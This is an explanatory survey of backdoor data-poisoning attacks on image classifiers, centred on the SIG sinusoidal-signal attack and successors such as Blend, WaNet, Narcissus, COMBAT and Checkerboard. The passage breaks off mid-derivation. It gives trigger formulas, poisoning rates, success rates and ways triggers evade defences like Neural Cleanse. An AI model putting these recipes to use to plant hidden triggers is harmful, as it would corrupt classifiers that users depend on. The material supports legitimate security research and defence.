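# Backdoor attacks with global and sample-specific triggers: the SIG sinusoidal-signal attack and its successors

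## What is a backdoor attack, and what are global and sample-specific triggers?

A backdoor attack, which some papers call a trojan, plants hidden behaviour in a neural network, usually during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a change chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, the model gives the output the attacker wants. In image classification, that output is usually one fixed class, called the target class. For example, a face recognition system with a backdoor might identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the same senior employee. The first demonstrations date from 2017, and most of them used a visible trigger in one part of the image, such as a sticker on a road sign. Many later attacks use a global trigger, which changes all or most of the image, or a sample-specific trigger, which is computed separately for each image.

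### How altered training data implants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes an image's pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training requires images with correct labels. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. The trainer then checks the model's accuracy on images held back from training.

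This procedure does not distinguish a useful regularity from a planted one. Suppose several hundred training images have a white square in one corner and are all labeled "speed limit". Learning to connect the square with that label lowers the loss, and so does learning what the signs look like. A large network can learn both. None of the held-back images contains a white square, so the model still scores well on the accuracy check.

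Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *BadNets*. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner (which is always dark in the originals), gave the copies a wrong label and retrained the network. They ran 90 versions, one for every way of mislabeling one digit as another. Across these versions, the model failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some filters in the network's first layer responded only to the trigger.

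Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on American road signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The models classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The effect partly survived retraining for another task. After a user retrained the last layers of a backdoored model on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones.

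The BadNets trigger is a fixed patch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger over the whole picture instead, in an attack now known as Blend. It mixes every image x with one key picture k:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

The blend ratio α sets how strongly the key shows through. Chen and colleagues attacked a face recognition model using a Hello Kitty cartoon and a random noise pattern as keys. At α = 0.2, the noise pattern is hardly visible, and 115 poisoned photographs were enough to implant the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poison.

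The attacker may use a stronger trigger at test time than in training, and in this case needed one for the attack to work reliably. The same model classified 97% of triggered faces as the target person when the test images had α = 0.5, but only 54% at α = 0.2 and under 2% at α = 0.1. Chen and colleagues also noted that their method is hard to use in front of a camera, because a person can put on glasses but cannot easily blend a pattern into the entire picture.

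### Labels, and what the attacker controls

BadNets and Blend are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who looks through the training set can notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. The SIG attack from *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) adds a faint wave to such images.

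The attacker's access determines whether labels matter at all. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) lists three routes to a backdoor: poisoning the data alone, poisoning the data while also interfering with training, and editing the finished model. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with very little access, who adds a few photographs to the training set without knowing the rest of it or the model's architecture. In the BadNets paper, the attacker is the outside firm that the user has paid to train the model, and can change any setting during training. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, still classifies BadNets as data poisoning because its recipe needs only altered data.

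A defender's access to the training data depends on how much of the training process the attacker controls. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes between full and partial control. Under full control, the attacker trains the model and the user receives only the finished product, so the attacker can mislabel training images without the user seeing them. Under partial control, an honest trainer can inspect the data, so wrong labels or a visible trigger could reveal the attack.

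A table of success rates can mislead because attacks require different levels of access. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains the classifier together with the network that generates the triggers, so that each adapts to the other. An attacker who can only supply images cannot do this. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) only poison data, and they argue that Nguyen and Tran's method is much less of a threat in practice because the attacker must control the training loss. Wu and colleagues classify six of their twenty attacks as sample-specific, and five of those six require control of training. Ranking attacks by trigger type would therefore largely rank them by the access they require. For this reason, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) decline to produce a leaderboard in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*,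 although they measured ten attacks under one protocol.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) warned that results depend on the experimental set-up, even when attackers have the same access. For example, Tajalli and colleagues reported that Blend succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when 5% of the training set was poisoned. It succeeded on 73.5% in Imagenette, which has larger photographs, when 0.3% was poisoned.

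### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues leave out images of the target class because the model should give them that label anyway. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a formula that covers the whole test set. With ten classes of equal size, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% under that formula.

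The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, measured over either the whole training set or the target class. The two rates can differ greatly. In the Blend experiment, 115 photographs are about 0.02% of a collection of some 600,000. But the collection covers 1,283 people, with roughly 470 pictures each on average, so the same 115 would make up about a fifth of an average person's class. In clean-label attacks, the size of the target class also limits the whole-set rate. CIFAR-100 has a hundred equal classes, so altering every image in one class poisons just 1% of the dataset. Tajalli and colleagues used a whole-set rate of 0.7% for their clean-label attacks on CIFAR-100, which is 70% of the target class. The letter α stands for the whole-set rate in Guo and colleagues' overview, the target-class rate in the SIG paper and the blend ratio in Chen and colleagues'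 work.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses in decibels how close a triggered image is to its original. For pixel values from 0 to 255 the formula is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. Higher values mean closer images.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, and 10,000 test images. Suppose a clean-label attacker adds a faint pattern to 1,000 training images of the class "ship". The poisoning rate is then 2% of the whole training set and 20% of the target class. If the trained model classifies 9,400 of the clean test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker then adds the pattern to the 9,000 test images that do not show ships. If the model classifies 8,100 of them as ships, the ASR is 90%. If the pattern moves every pixel value up or down by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR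 is about 28 dB. Halving the change to 5 raises the PSNR to about 34 dB.

PSNR averages the error over the whole image, so it is a poor guide to whether a person would notice the change. A white square of 3 × 3 pixels on a black corner of the same image gives about 21 dB, lower than the faint pattern's score, although it leaves more than 99% of the image unchanged.

### The datasets

Five image datasets recur throughout the experiments. The sizes below are the ones *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used for the first four and Li and colleagues used for the last.

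| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Image size | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32 × 32 | 39,252 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities, grouped by three yes-or-no attributes such as smiling | 8 | 64 × 64 | 202,599 |
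| ImageNet subset | Larger photographs of many kinds of object | 200 | 224 × 224 | 100,000 |

Researchers use different subsets of these datasets. Barni and colleagues kept only the 16 most common GTSRB classes, and other groups use ready-made ImageNet subsets such as Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. Baseline accuracy also varies. A good model classifies over 99% of MNIST digits correctly, but Nguyen and Tran's CelebA models reached only about 79%.

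### Three forms of trigger

Write x for an image. The residual is what remains after subtracting the original image from the triggered one, pixel by pixel.

The simplest global trigger adds the same grid of numbers v to every image x, giving x + v. The residual is always v, except where pixel values are clipped at the ends of their range. SIG has this form. Blend almost does, but its residual, α(k − x), depends on the image. If the key k is mid-grey and α is 0.2, Blend brightens a black pixel by about 26 levels and darkens a white one by about 25.

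A trigger may instead be a fixed transformation, W(x), such as a colour filter or a warp. This is called a filter-style trigger. The residual, W(x) − x, depends on the image even though the transformation is always the same. For example, WaNet, the attack in Nguyen and Tran's 2021 paper, shifts the pixels of every image along the same smooth field of small displacements. The shift changes nothing in a patch of even blue sky, because each pixel receives the value of an identical neighbour, but it changes many pixel values along the edge of a roof.

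In the third form, x + G(x), a generator G produces a pattern for each image. Li and colleagues use a neural network that hides a short string of text in each picture as faint noise, which differs from picture to picture. (In their paper, G(x) denotes the whole poisoned image, not just the added pattern.) The formula simplifies some attacks. The Input-Aware attack of 2020 also generates a pattern for each image, but uses a mask to replace pixels with the pattern instead of adding it. Wu and colleagues class that trigger as local, so a sample-specific trigger need not be global.

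Papers differ on where to draw the line between the last two forms. Wu and colleagues list WaNet as sample-specific because its residual differs between images. Warps and generators are still worth separating, because WaNet's displacement field is computed from a 4 × 4 grid of control points with two coordinates each, so the same 32 numbers define the trigger for every image, whereas G is an entire network.

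### Why these triggers strain the early defences

Several early defences looked for one small fixed patch. The best known, *Neural Cleanse* by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images of all other classes to a given class. It repeats this for every class and reports a backdoor if one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest. This method, called trigger inversion, assumes that the trigger is small and that one pattern works on every image. A signal x + v satisfies the second assumption but not the first, because it covers the whole image. W(x) has no single pattern to find, because the change at each pixel depends on the pixels around it. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, reports that earlier inversion methods missed image-style triggers. With x + G(x), a pattern recovered from one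 image may not work on the next. Li and colleagues extend the argument to other early defences, including STRIP, which overlays other images on a suspect input and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. Much of this argument comes from people proposing new attacks, and a trigger that breaks a defence's assumptions can still be detected. When Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet in the ordinary way, the model learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. To evade detection, they had to add training images with other, random warps and correct labels.

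## How does the sinusoidal-signal (SIG) attack work, and how well did it work?

SIG is the simplest example of the additive form x + v. Barni and colleagues at the University of Siena presented it at an IEEE image-processing conference in 2019. SIG stands for "sinusoidal signal", although about half of their experiments used a different pattern.

### The procedure

1. The attacker chooses a target class t and a signal v, which is a grid of numbers the same size as the images.
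2. The attacker takes a fraction α of the training images in class t and replaces each image x with x + v. The labels already say t, so they stay correct.
3. The victim trains a network f on the whole dataset in the usual way.
4. At test time, the attacker adds v to an image from any other class. The attack succeeds if f(x + v) = t.

The attacker does not need to know the network's architecture or have a surrogate model, because v comes from a simple formula. The attacker only needs access to part of one class. The target-class rate is α, which Guo and colleagues later called β.

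SIG also lets the attacker wait until test time to choose which images to disguise, because it alters only training images from the target class. In the dirty-label attacks that Barni and colleagues describe, the attacker must choose the source class before training. In principle, an attacker with a separate signal for each class could make the model misclassify images of any class as any other.

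### Sufficient but not necessary

For the attack to work properly, the signal should be sufficient but not necessary for the network to predict the target class t. If it is sufficient, the network assigns any image carrying it to t. If it were also necessary, the network would stop recognising ordinary images of class t, and the victim would notice the poor accuracy.

The fraction α controls this balance. If α is too small, the signal appears too rarely for the network to learn it, but if α is too large, the network relies on the signal and fails to learn what members of the class look like. In the slides for their conference talk, Barni and colleagues observe that a higher α gives a higher success rate, and ask why the attacker should not set α to 1.

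Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022), later tested SIG on CIFAR-10 with a standard network, PreAct-ResNet18. When they altered half of the target class's training images, clean accuracy was 93.64%, close to the 93.90% of a network trained without poison. When they altered the entire class, clean accuracy fell to 84.48%. The target class makes up a tenth of the test set, so this loss of about nine percentage points is consistent with the network failing on nearly every ordinary image of that class. Altering the entire class instead of half raised the attack's success rate only from 97.09% to 98.27%.

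### The ramp, the triangle and the sine

Barni and colleagues used three signals. In the formulas below, i is the row, j is the column and m is the number of columns. None of the formulas depends on i, so each signal is constant down each column.

- Ramp: v(i,j) = jΔ/m
- Triangle: v(i,j) = jΔ/m in the left half of the image, and (m − j)Δ/m in the right half
- Sine: v(i,j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

The ramp adds brightness that increases from left to right, reaching Δ at the right edge. The triangle rises to Δ/2 in the middle and falls again. (The conference slides swap the triangle's two halves, which gives a dip in the middle.) The sine produces vertical stripes that vary between +Δ and −Δ, with f complete waves across the image.

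The right signal depends on the images. It must be too weak for people to notice, but the network must be able to detect it with the same kind of features it uses to classify clean images. MNIST digits sit on an almost uniform dark background. A slow ramp makes that background vary slightly, which a network detects easily but people do not notice. The ramp also has no negative values, whereas the negative half of a sine wave would disappear on a black background because pixel values cannot go below zero.

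Barni and colleagues expected a ramp to be hard to detect in photographs of traffic signs, which are full of texture and uneven light, and their tests confirmed this. They therefore switched to the sine and added it to all three colour channels. The sine works better, possibly because a ramp resembles ordinary shading, while evenly spaced stripes across a whole photograph are rare.

### A worked example

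The traffic-sign images are 32 pixels wide, and the attack used Δ = 20 and f = 6, so each wave is about 5.33 pixels long (32/6). The signal is about 18.5, 14.1, −7.7 and −20 in the first four columns. A mid-grey pixel (128) becomes about 146 in the first column and 108 in the fourth.

The square of a sine wave averages one half, so the mean squared error is Δ²/2 = 200. This gives a PSNR of

10 · log₁₀(255² / 200) ≈ 25.1 dB

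before clipping. Barni and colleagues describe the stripes at this strength as almost, but not perfectly, invisible. Raising Δ lowers the PSNR to about 21.6 dB at 30, 19.1 dB at 40 and 15.6 dB at 60.

The ramp with Δ = 40 on a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image gives a PSNR of only about 20.6 dB before clipping, yet Barni and colleagues consider it invisible.

Each traffic-sign class has about 1,000 training images. With α = 0.2, the attacker alters about 200 of them, or 1.25% of the 16,000 training images.

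### Results on handwritten digits

For MNIST, Barni and colleagues trained a small convolutional network that was about 99% accurate without an attack. Their first test used the digit 3 as the target, with α = 0.3 and a ramp strength of 30 during training. The network still classified clean digits almost perfectly, but it labelled most digits carrying the ramp as 3. A stronger ramp at test time made the attack more successful.

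They then repeated the attack with four other target digits. The training strength was 30 throughout. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the nine non-target digits.

| Target digit | α | Test strength 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 77% | 83% | 91% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 71% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 85% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 23% | 27% | 34% | 44% |
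| 4 | 0.3 | 67% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 69% | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| 7 | 0.2 | 28% | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| 7 | 0.3 | 49% | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 70% | 77% | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 67% | 75% | 86% | 89% |
| 9 | 0.3 | 73% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| 9 | 0.4 | 91% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

The attack's success depends heavily on the target digit when α is low. At α = 0.2 and a test strength of 30, the attack succeeded on 77% of images when the target was 2 but on only 23% when it was 4. Raising α to 0.4 increased the success rate for target 4 to 69%. A higher α did not always help, as the rate for target 2 was slightly lower at α = 0.3 than at 0.2. Clean accuracy stayed above 97% even at α = 0.4.

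Success dropped quickly below α = 0.2. Barni and colleagues conclude that keeping the labels correct requires a poisoning rate about ten times higher, citing an earlier dirty-label attack that needed only 1% to 4% of samples. They do not say whether the 1% to 4% refers to one class or to the whole training set. The difference is important because 20% to 40% of one MNIST class is only 2% to 4% of the whole set.

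### Results on traffic signs

The second experiment used 16 classes of German traffic signs and LeNet-5, an early and very small convolutional network. Without an attack, the network reached about 98% accuracy. The attacker added the sine from the worked example to 20% of the target class's images. Clean accuracy remained above 95% for every class.

| Target sign | Test strength 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
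|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 | 73% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Another speed limit | 39% | 62% | 76% | 87% |
| A prohibition sign | 52% | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| A danger sign | 26% | 48% | 60% | 78% |

These figures overstate how well the attack worked, because each averages only the seven classes on which it worked best, out of fifteen possible source classes. The true average must lie between 7/15 of the printed figure, if the attack never worked on the other eight classes, and the full printed figure, if it worked equally well on them. At a test strength of 20, that range is 12% to 26% for the danger sign and 34% to 73% for the 50 limit.

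The attack also depended on a stronger signal at test time than in training. When both strengths were 20, three of the four targets had success rates of about 50% or less, even on the seven best classes. Tripling the test strength raised those three to between 78% and 93%. Barni and colleagues point out that a stronger test signal does not make the poisoned training images easier to spot. It does make the test images more conspicuous, which matters if anyone inspects the network's inputs.

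Raising α helped little here, unlike on MNIST. A stronger training signal would have helped, but it would also have made the stripes in the training set more visible. When the target was the 50 speed-limit sign, other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to attack, probably because they already look similar to it.

Barni and colleagues do not report how a clean network responds to the same signals in either experiment, which would have been a useful control. A strong ramp or wave may cause some errors by itself, and a few of those images will be assigned to the target class by chance. The results at strengths of 60 and 80 may therefore slightly overstate what the network learned from the poisoned images.

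### Two targets in one model

Barni and colleagues also tried to plant two backdoors at once. On MNIST, they added the ramp to 40% of the 5s and the triangle to 40% of the 9s. Each signal usually produced its own target digit, but the network sometimes classified images with the ramp as 9s. They suggest the signals may be too similar. The formulas support this, since the two are identical across half of the image.

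The traffic-sign experiments used two sine waves, with f = 6 for the 50 speed-limit sign and f = 3 for the prohibition sign. The results below again cover only the seven best classes.

| Target sign | Attack | Test strength 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 | One target, f = 6 | 79% | 83% |
| Speed limit 50 | Two targets, f = 6 | 80% | 90% |
| Prohibition sign | One target, f = 6 | 83% | 93% |
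| Prohibition sign | Two targets, f = 3 | 56% | 67% |

The backdoor for the 50 limit was no less effective when the network also contained a second backdoor. The one for the prohibition sign was much less effective, but its wave had also changed from six cycles to three, so the experiment cannot show whether the second backdoor or the lower frequency was responsible.

Barni and colleagues called the attack effective "to some extent" on traffic signs. They left it to future work to find signals that are weaker and require the attacker to alter fewer images.

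### SIG as a standard baseline

SIG was one of the eight attacks included in BackdoorBench at its release in 2022. Wu and colleagues chose attacks that were either classic or recently published at leading venues, and left out methods that were hard to reproduce. SIG is easy to reproduce because its trigger is a single line of arithmetic. By contrast, the benchmark's version of the sample-specific attack by Li and colleagues first trains a separate network for 140,000 steps to produce the triggers.

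The benchmark still included SIG after expanding to twenty attacks in 2024. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) calls SIG a classic clean-label attack and uses it as one of four baselines.

The benchmark's version differs from the original in several ways.

| Setting | Original traffic-sign experiment | BackdoorBench on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training strength Δ | 20 | 40 |
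| Test strength | 20 to 60 | 40 |
| Frequency f | 6 | 6 |
| Target class | Four classes, one at a time | Class 0 |
| Images altered | 20% of the target class | 0.1% to 10% of the whole set |
| Success rate covers | The seven best source classes | All nine other classes |

The most important change is that the benchmark's training images carry a wave twice as strong as the original, with a PSNR of about 19 dB instead of 25 dB. BackdoorBench's documentation page *attack.SIG* also lists the strength, frequency, poisoning rate and target class as adjustable parameters. Anyone comparing SIG results from two papers should therefore check the strength first.

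BackdoorBench also measures the poisoning rate over the whole training set, so the size of the target class limits SIG to 10% on CIFAR-10 and to 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of equal size.

Wu and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18:

| Share of whole set | Share of target class | Images altered | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
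| 0.1% | 1% | 50 | 93.73% | 41.27% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 250 | 93.80% | 82.43% |
| 1% | 10% | 500 | 93.82% | 83.40% |
| 5% | 50% | 2,500 | 93.64% | 97.09% |
| 10% | 100% | 5,000 | 84.48% | 98.27% |

SIG looks much more efficient here than in the original paper. Altering 5% of the target class gave a success rate of 82%, whereas Barni and colleagues saw success fall quickly when they altered less than 20%. The stronger wave probably explains part of the difference, but the images and the network were also different.

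The wave also causes errors unrelated to the target class. In the run with 50 altered images, the network assigned 41% of triggered images to the target class and classified 42% correctly. It put the remaining 16% or so in other wrong classes, whereas it misclassified only about 6% of clean images. At this strength, the stripes evidently disturb the network whether or not it has learned to associate them with the target.

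Not knowing the network's architecture hindered the attacker only slightly. With 1% of the whole training set poisoned, SIG's success rates were between 80% and 84% on PreAct-ResNet18 and three of the four other networks. On the fourth, EfficientNet-B3, the success rate was under 4%, but it was about 42% with only 0.1% of the set poisoned. EfficientNet-B3's accuracy on clean images was only about 65% even without poisoning, so its results are weak evidence about SIG.

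Wu and colleagues also found that the attack worked better at higher frequencies. On PreAct-ResNet18, the success rate rose from 48% at f = 1 to 90% at f = 3 and 97% at f = 5, and VGG-19 showed the same pattern. The lower frequency is therefore a plausible cause of the weak result for the prohibition sign in the two-target test, although that test used different images and a different network.

In the 2024 version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested the original paper's advice to use a stronger signal at test time. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with signal strengths of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and tested each network at all five. Stronger test signals generally gave higher success rates if the training signal was strong enough for the network to learn. Networks that had learned a weak signal also responded to stronger ones, but weak test signals often failed to activate the backdoor.

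## Why is a faint signal hard to implant when labels stay correct, and what made it easier?

Barni and colleagues had to alter at least a fifth of a class to implant SIG because they left every label correct. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much correct labels weaken an attack when only 25 CIFAR-10 images are altered. When they also changed the labels, the BadNets patch succeeded on 88% of triggered images and Blend on 78%. With correct labels, the rates were 2.6% and 1.4%.

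### Why correct labels get in the way

A network can predict the label "ship" from the hull and water in a photograph of a ship, so a faint wave across the photograph adds almost nothing to the prediction. In a dirty-label attack, the photograph might show a dog labelled "ship", and only the trigger helps to predict the label.

A mislabelled image can produce a much larger training correction than a correctly labelled one. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Each training step corrects the score of that class in proportion to 1 − p. If the network gives a correctly labelled ship a 99% chance of being a ship, this factor is 0.01. If it gives a dog mislabelled as a ship a 1% chance of being a ship, the factor is 0.99, so the correction is 99 times larger. The correction strengthens the response to whatever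 the image contains, including the trigger. Correctly labelled images can still teach the trigger early in training, before the network has learned to recognize ships, which may be why SIG works when enough images carry the wave.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) tested the simplest clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, which adds a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of images from the target class and changes nothing else. Even with a quarter of the class altered (1,250 images), the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With wrong labels, about 75 images were enough.

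Altering still more images works, but it lowers accuracy on the target class, as it does with SIG. Zeng and colleagues found that BadNets and Blend with correct labels passed a 90% success rate once about 70% of the target class's images carried the trigger. By then, accuracy on ordinary images of that class had dropped from 94% to around 85%.

### Making the images harder to recognise

Tsipras and colleagues concluded that an attacker should first make the poisoned images harder to classify, so that the network is more likely to learn to use the trigger. The change must be small enough that a person still agrees with the label. They tested two ways of making such changes.

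One method uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The attacker finds the list that best reproduces an image from the target class and the list that best reproduces an image from another class. The attacker then moves a fifth of the way from the first list to the second and generates a new image, such as a frog with faint traces of a horse.

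The other way worked better. It uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change calculated to make a classifier fail. The attacker trains a separate classifier with parameters θ and solves

x_adv = arg max L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

where L is the loss and y is the correct label. In words, the attacker looks for the image within distance ε of the original that the classifier finds hardest. Tsipras and colleagues used ε = 300. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is a change of about 5.4 levels per value. The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the label.

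With this method, 75 altered images with a fully visible corner pattern gave a success rate above 50% for half of the target classes. A much fainter pattern needed about 300 images, or 6% of the class. Tsipras and colleagues also had to copy the pattern into all four corners, because standard training flips and crops images at random, which made a pattern in one corner almost useless.

They then checked whether the method worked for the reason they had given. Throughout training, the network's loss on the poisoned images was low when the trigger was present and high when they removed it, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them.

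A little random noise on the poisoned images improved the attack, but a lot of noise weakened it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a network trained on images with little recognisable content learns a link to the trigger that is too weak to override the clear features of a test image. This may also be why the GAN images, which were blurry, worked less well.

In its main form, the attack requires the attacker to know the victim's architecture and training procedure and to have data from every class. Perturbations computed on a different architecture and a different dataset were less effective, but they still worked better than the simple attack.

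### Choosing images that are already hard to recognise

Some images are hard to classify even before anyone tampers with them, such as a ship photographed from an unusual angle. Earlier researchers had looked for such images by training a surrogate model on the whole dataset and recording which images it got wrong or repeatedly forgot. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025) wanted a method for an attacker who supplies only one class and can't see data from the others.

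Their main method requires no training. The attacker passes every target-class image x through a publicly available pretrained network g, which turns it into a list of features z = g(x). The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature lists:

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 1 − zᵢ·zⱼ / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖)

The attacker scores each image by its average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in the class, then puts the trigger on the images with the highest scores, which are least like the rest. In a second method, the attacker trains a classifier on the target class and unrelated outside images, then picks the target-class images with the highest loss.

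The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 victim model. The hard images come from the first method, which used a feature network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

| Trigger | Images poisoned | 5% of target class | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Random | 31% | 45% | 78% |
| BadNets | Hard | 90% | 92% | 99% |
| Blend | Random | 29% | 38% | 44% |
| Blend | Hard | 48% | 61% | 68% |
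| SIG | Random | 50% | 61% | 78% |
| SIG | Hard | 82% | 85% | 90% |

For SIG, 250 well-chosen images worked better than 1,000 random ones. The trigger was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of images.

The gains were smaller on traffic signs. With 10% of the target class poisoned, the best selection method raised SIG's success rate from 48% to 57%. One of the methods that uses outside images did slightly worse than random choice in that test, and on another architecture it lowered the rate from 34% to 29%. Features learned from everyday photographs are probably less useful for identifying unusual traffic signs.

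### Fitting the trigger to the target class

SIG's wave has nothing to do with the class it stands for. Zeng and colleagues argue that arbitrary triggers like this one are the reason clean-label attacks need so many images. Their attack, Narcissus, instead computes a pattern that a network already associates with the target class:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on public images of the same general kind, with none of the victim's classes among them. For the CIFAR-10 attack, Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet.
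2. The attacker trains the surrogate for five more passes on images of the target class t.
3. Gradient descent finds the pattern δ that minimises the total loss Σ L(f(x + δ), t) over the target-class images, where f is the surrogate. No pixel value may change by more than 16.
4. The attacker adds δ to a few target-class images and leaves their labels alone.
5. At test time, the attacker adds 3δ to an image of any other class.

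The attack adds the same δ to every image, so the trigger has the additive form x + v, as in SIG. But because δ makes members of the class look even more typical, learning it helps the network predict the class even when the label is correct. The attacker needs no data from the victim's other classes.

With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Narcissus succeeded on 97% of triggered images. Three poisoned images gave 99.9% on PubFig, a set of celebrity faces, and 50 gave 86% on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack also worked when the surrogate and victim models had different architectures. Success ranged from 82% to 100% across nine surrogate-victim pairings of three architectures on CIFAR-10.

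The attack's success also depends on which images are given the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues added the Narcissus trigger to 25 CIFAR-10 images. The attack then succeeded on 56% of triggered images when they had chosen the 25 at random, 90% when they had chosen hard images and 13% when they had chosen easy ones.

A pattern that resembles the target class might also fool a clean network. It would then be an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and the poisoning would be unnecessary. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues found this problem in *COMBAT*. An early version of their trigger succeeded on 95% of images in a poisoned network, but also on 91% in a clean one. They added a term to the generator's loss that requires a clean network to keep classifying triggered images correctly. The success rate then fell to 7% in the clean network and rose to 98% in the poisoned one.

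Narcissus trains its surrogate without the trigger, although the victim model will train on data that contains it. COMBAT instead trains two networks in turn, a surrogate classifier and a trigger generator. The surrogate takes a step on data in which some target-class images carry the current trigger, as they will in the victim's data. The generator then takes a step toward making the surrogate assign triggered images of every class to the target class. The generator computes a separate pattern for each image, keeps only the pattern's smoother components and blurs the result slightly.

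When Huynh and colleagues poisoned 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, half the target class, COMBAT succeeded on 98% of triggered images with a maximum trigger strength of 10, compared with 69% for SIG at a strength of 25. With only 25 poisoned images, COMBAT still reached 72% at a strength of 16, while SIG fell to 0.3% at its earlier strength. However, COMBAT's surrogate trains on every class, so the attacker needs far more data than for Narcissus. The attacker does not need to know the architecture, since the same trigger succeeded on at least 87% of images in three other types of network.

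### Checkerboard: a trigger derived from a formula

Narcissus and COMBAT need few images, but the attacker has to train networks to design the trigger. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed pattern could do as well without training or data. Their trigger brightens and darkens alternate pixels by the same amount, in a chessboard pattern. They derived it by working out which faint pattern would stand out most from the natural variation between images.

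We can treat a clean image as a random list x of pixel values. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. A triggered image is x + αδ, where α is the trigger strength and δ is the trigger pattern, with every entry between −1 and 1. Before clipping, adding a fixed pattern shifts the average image by αδ and leaves the covariance unchanged.

Now take a weighted sum of the pixel values, wᵀx. The Fisher discriminant ratio measures how well this sum separates clean images from triggered ones. It is the squared difference between the two averages, divided by the sum of the two variances:

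J(w) = α²(wᵀδ)² / (2wᵀΣw)

The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Substituting them gives

J = (α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

For a given strength, the most separable trigger is therefore the δ that maximises δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

This favours changes that natural images rarely contain. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, so they are usually bright or dark together. For a trigger that brightens both, δ = (1, 1), the expression equals 2/1.9, or about 1.05. For a trigger that brightens one and darkens the other, δ = (1, −1), it equals 2/0.1, or 20, even though both triggers change the pixels by the same amount.

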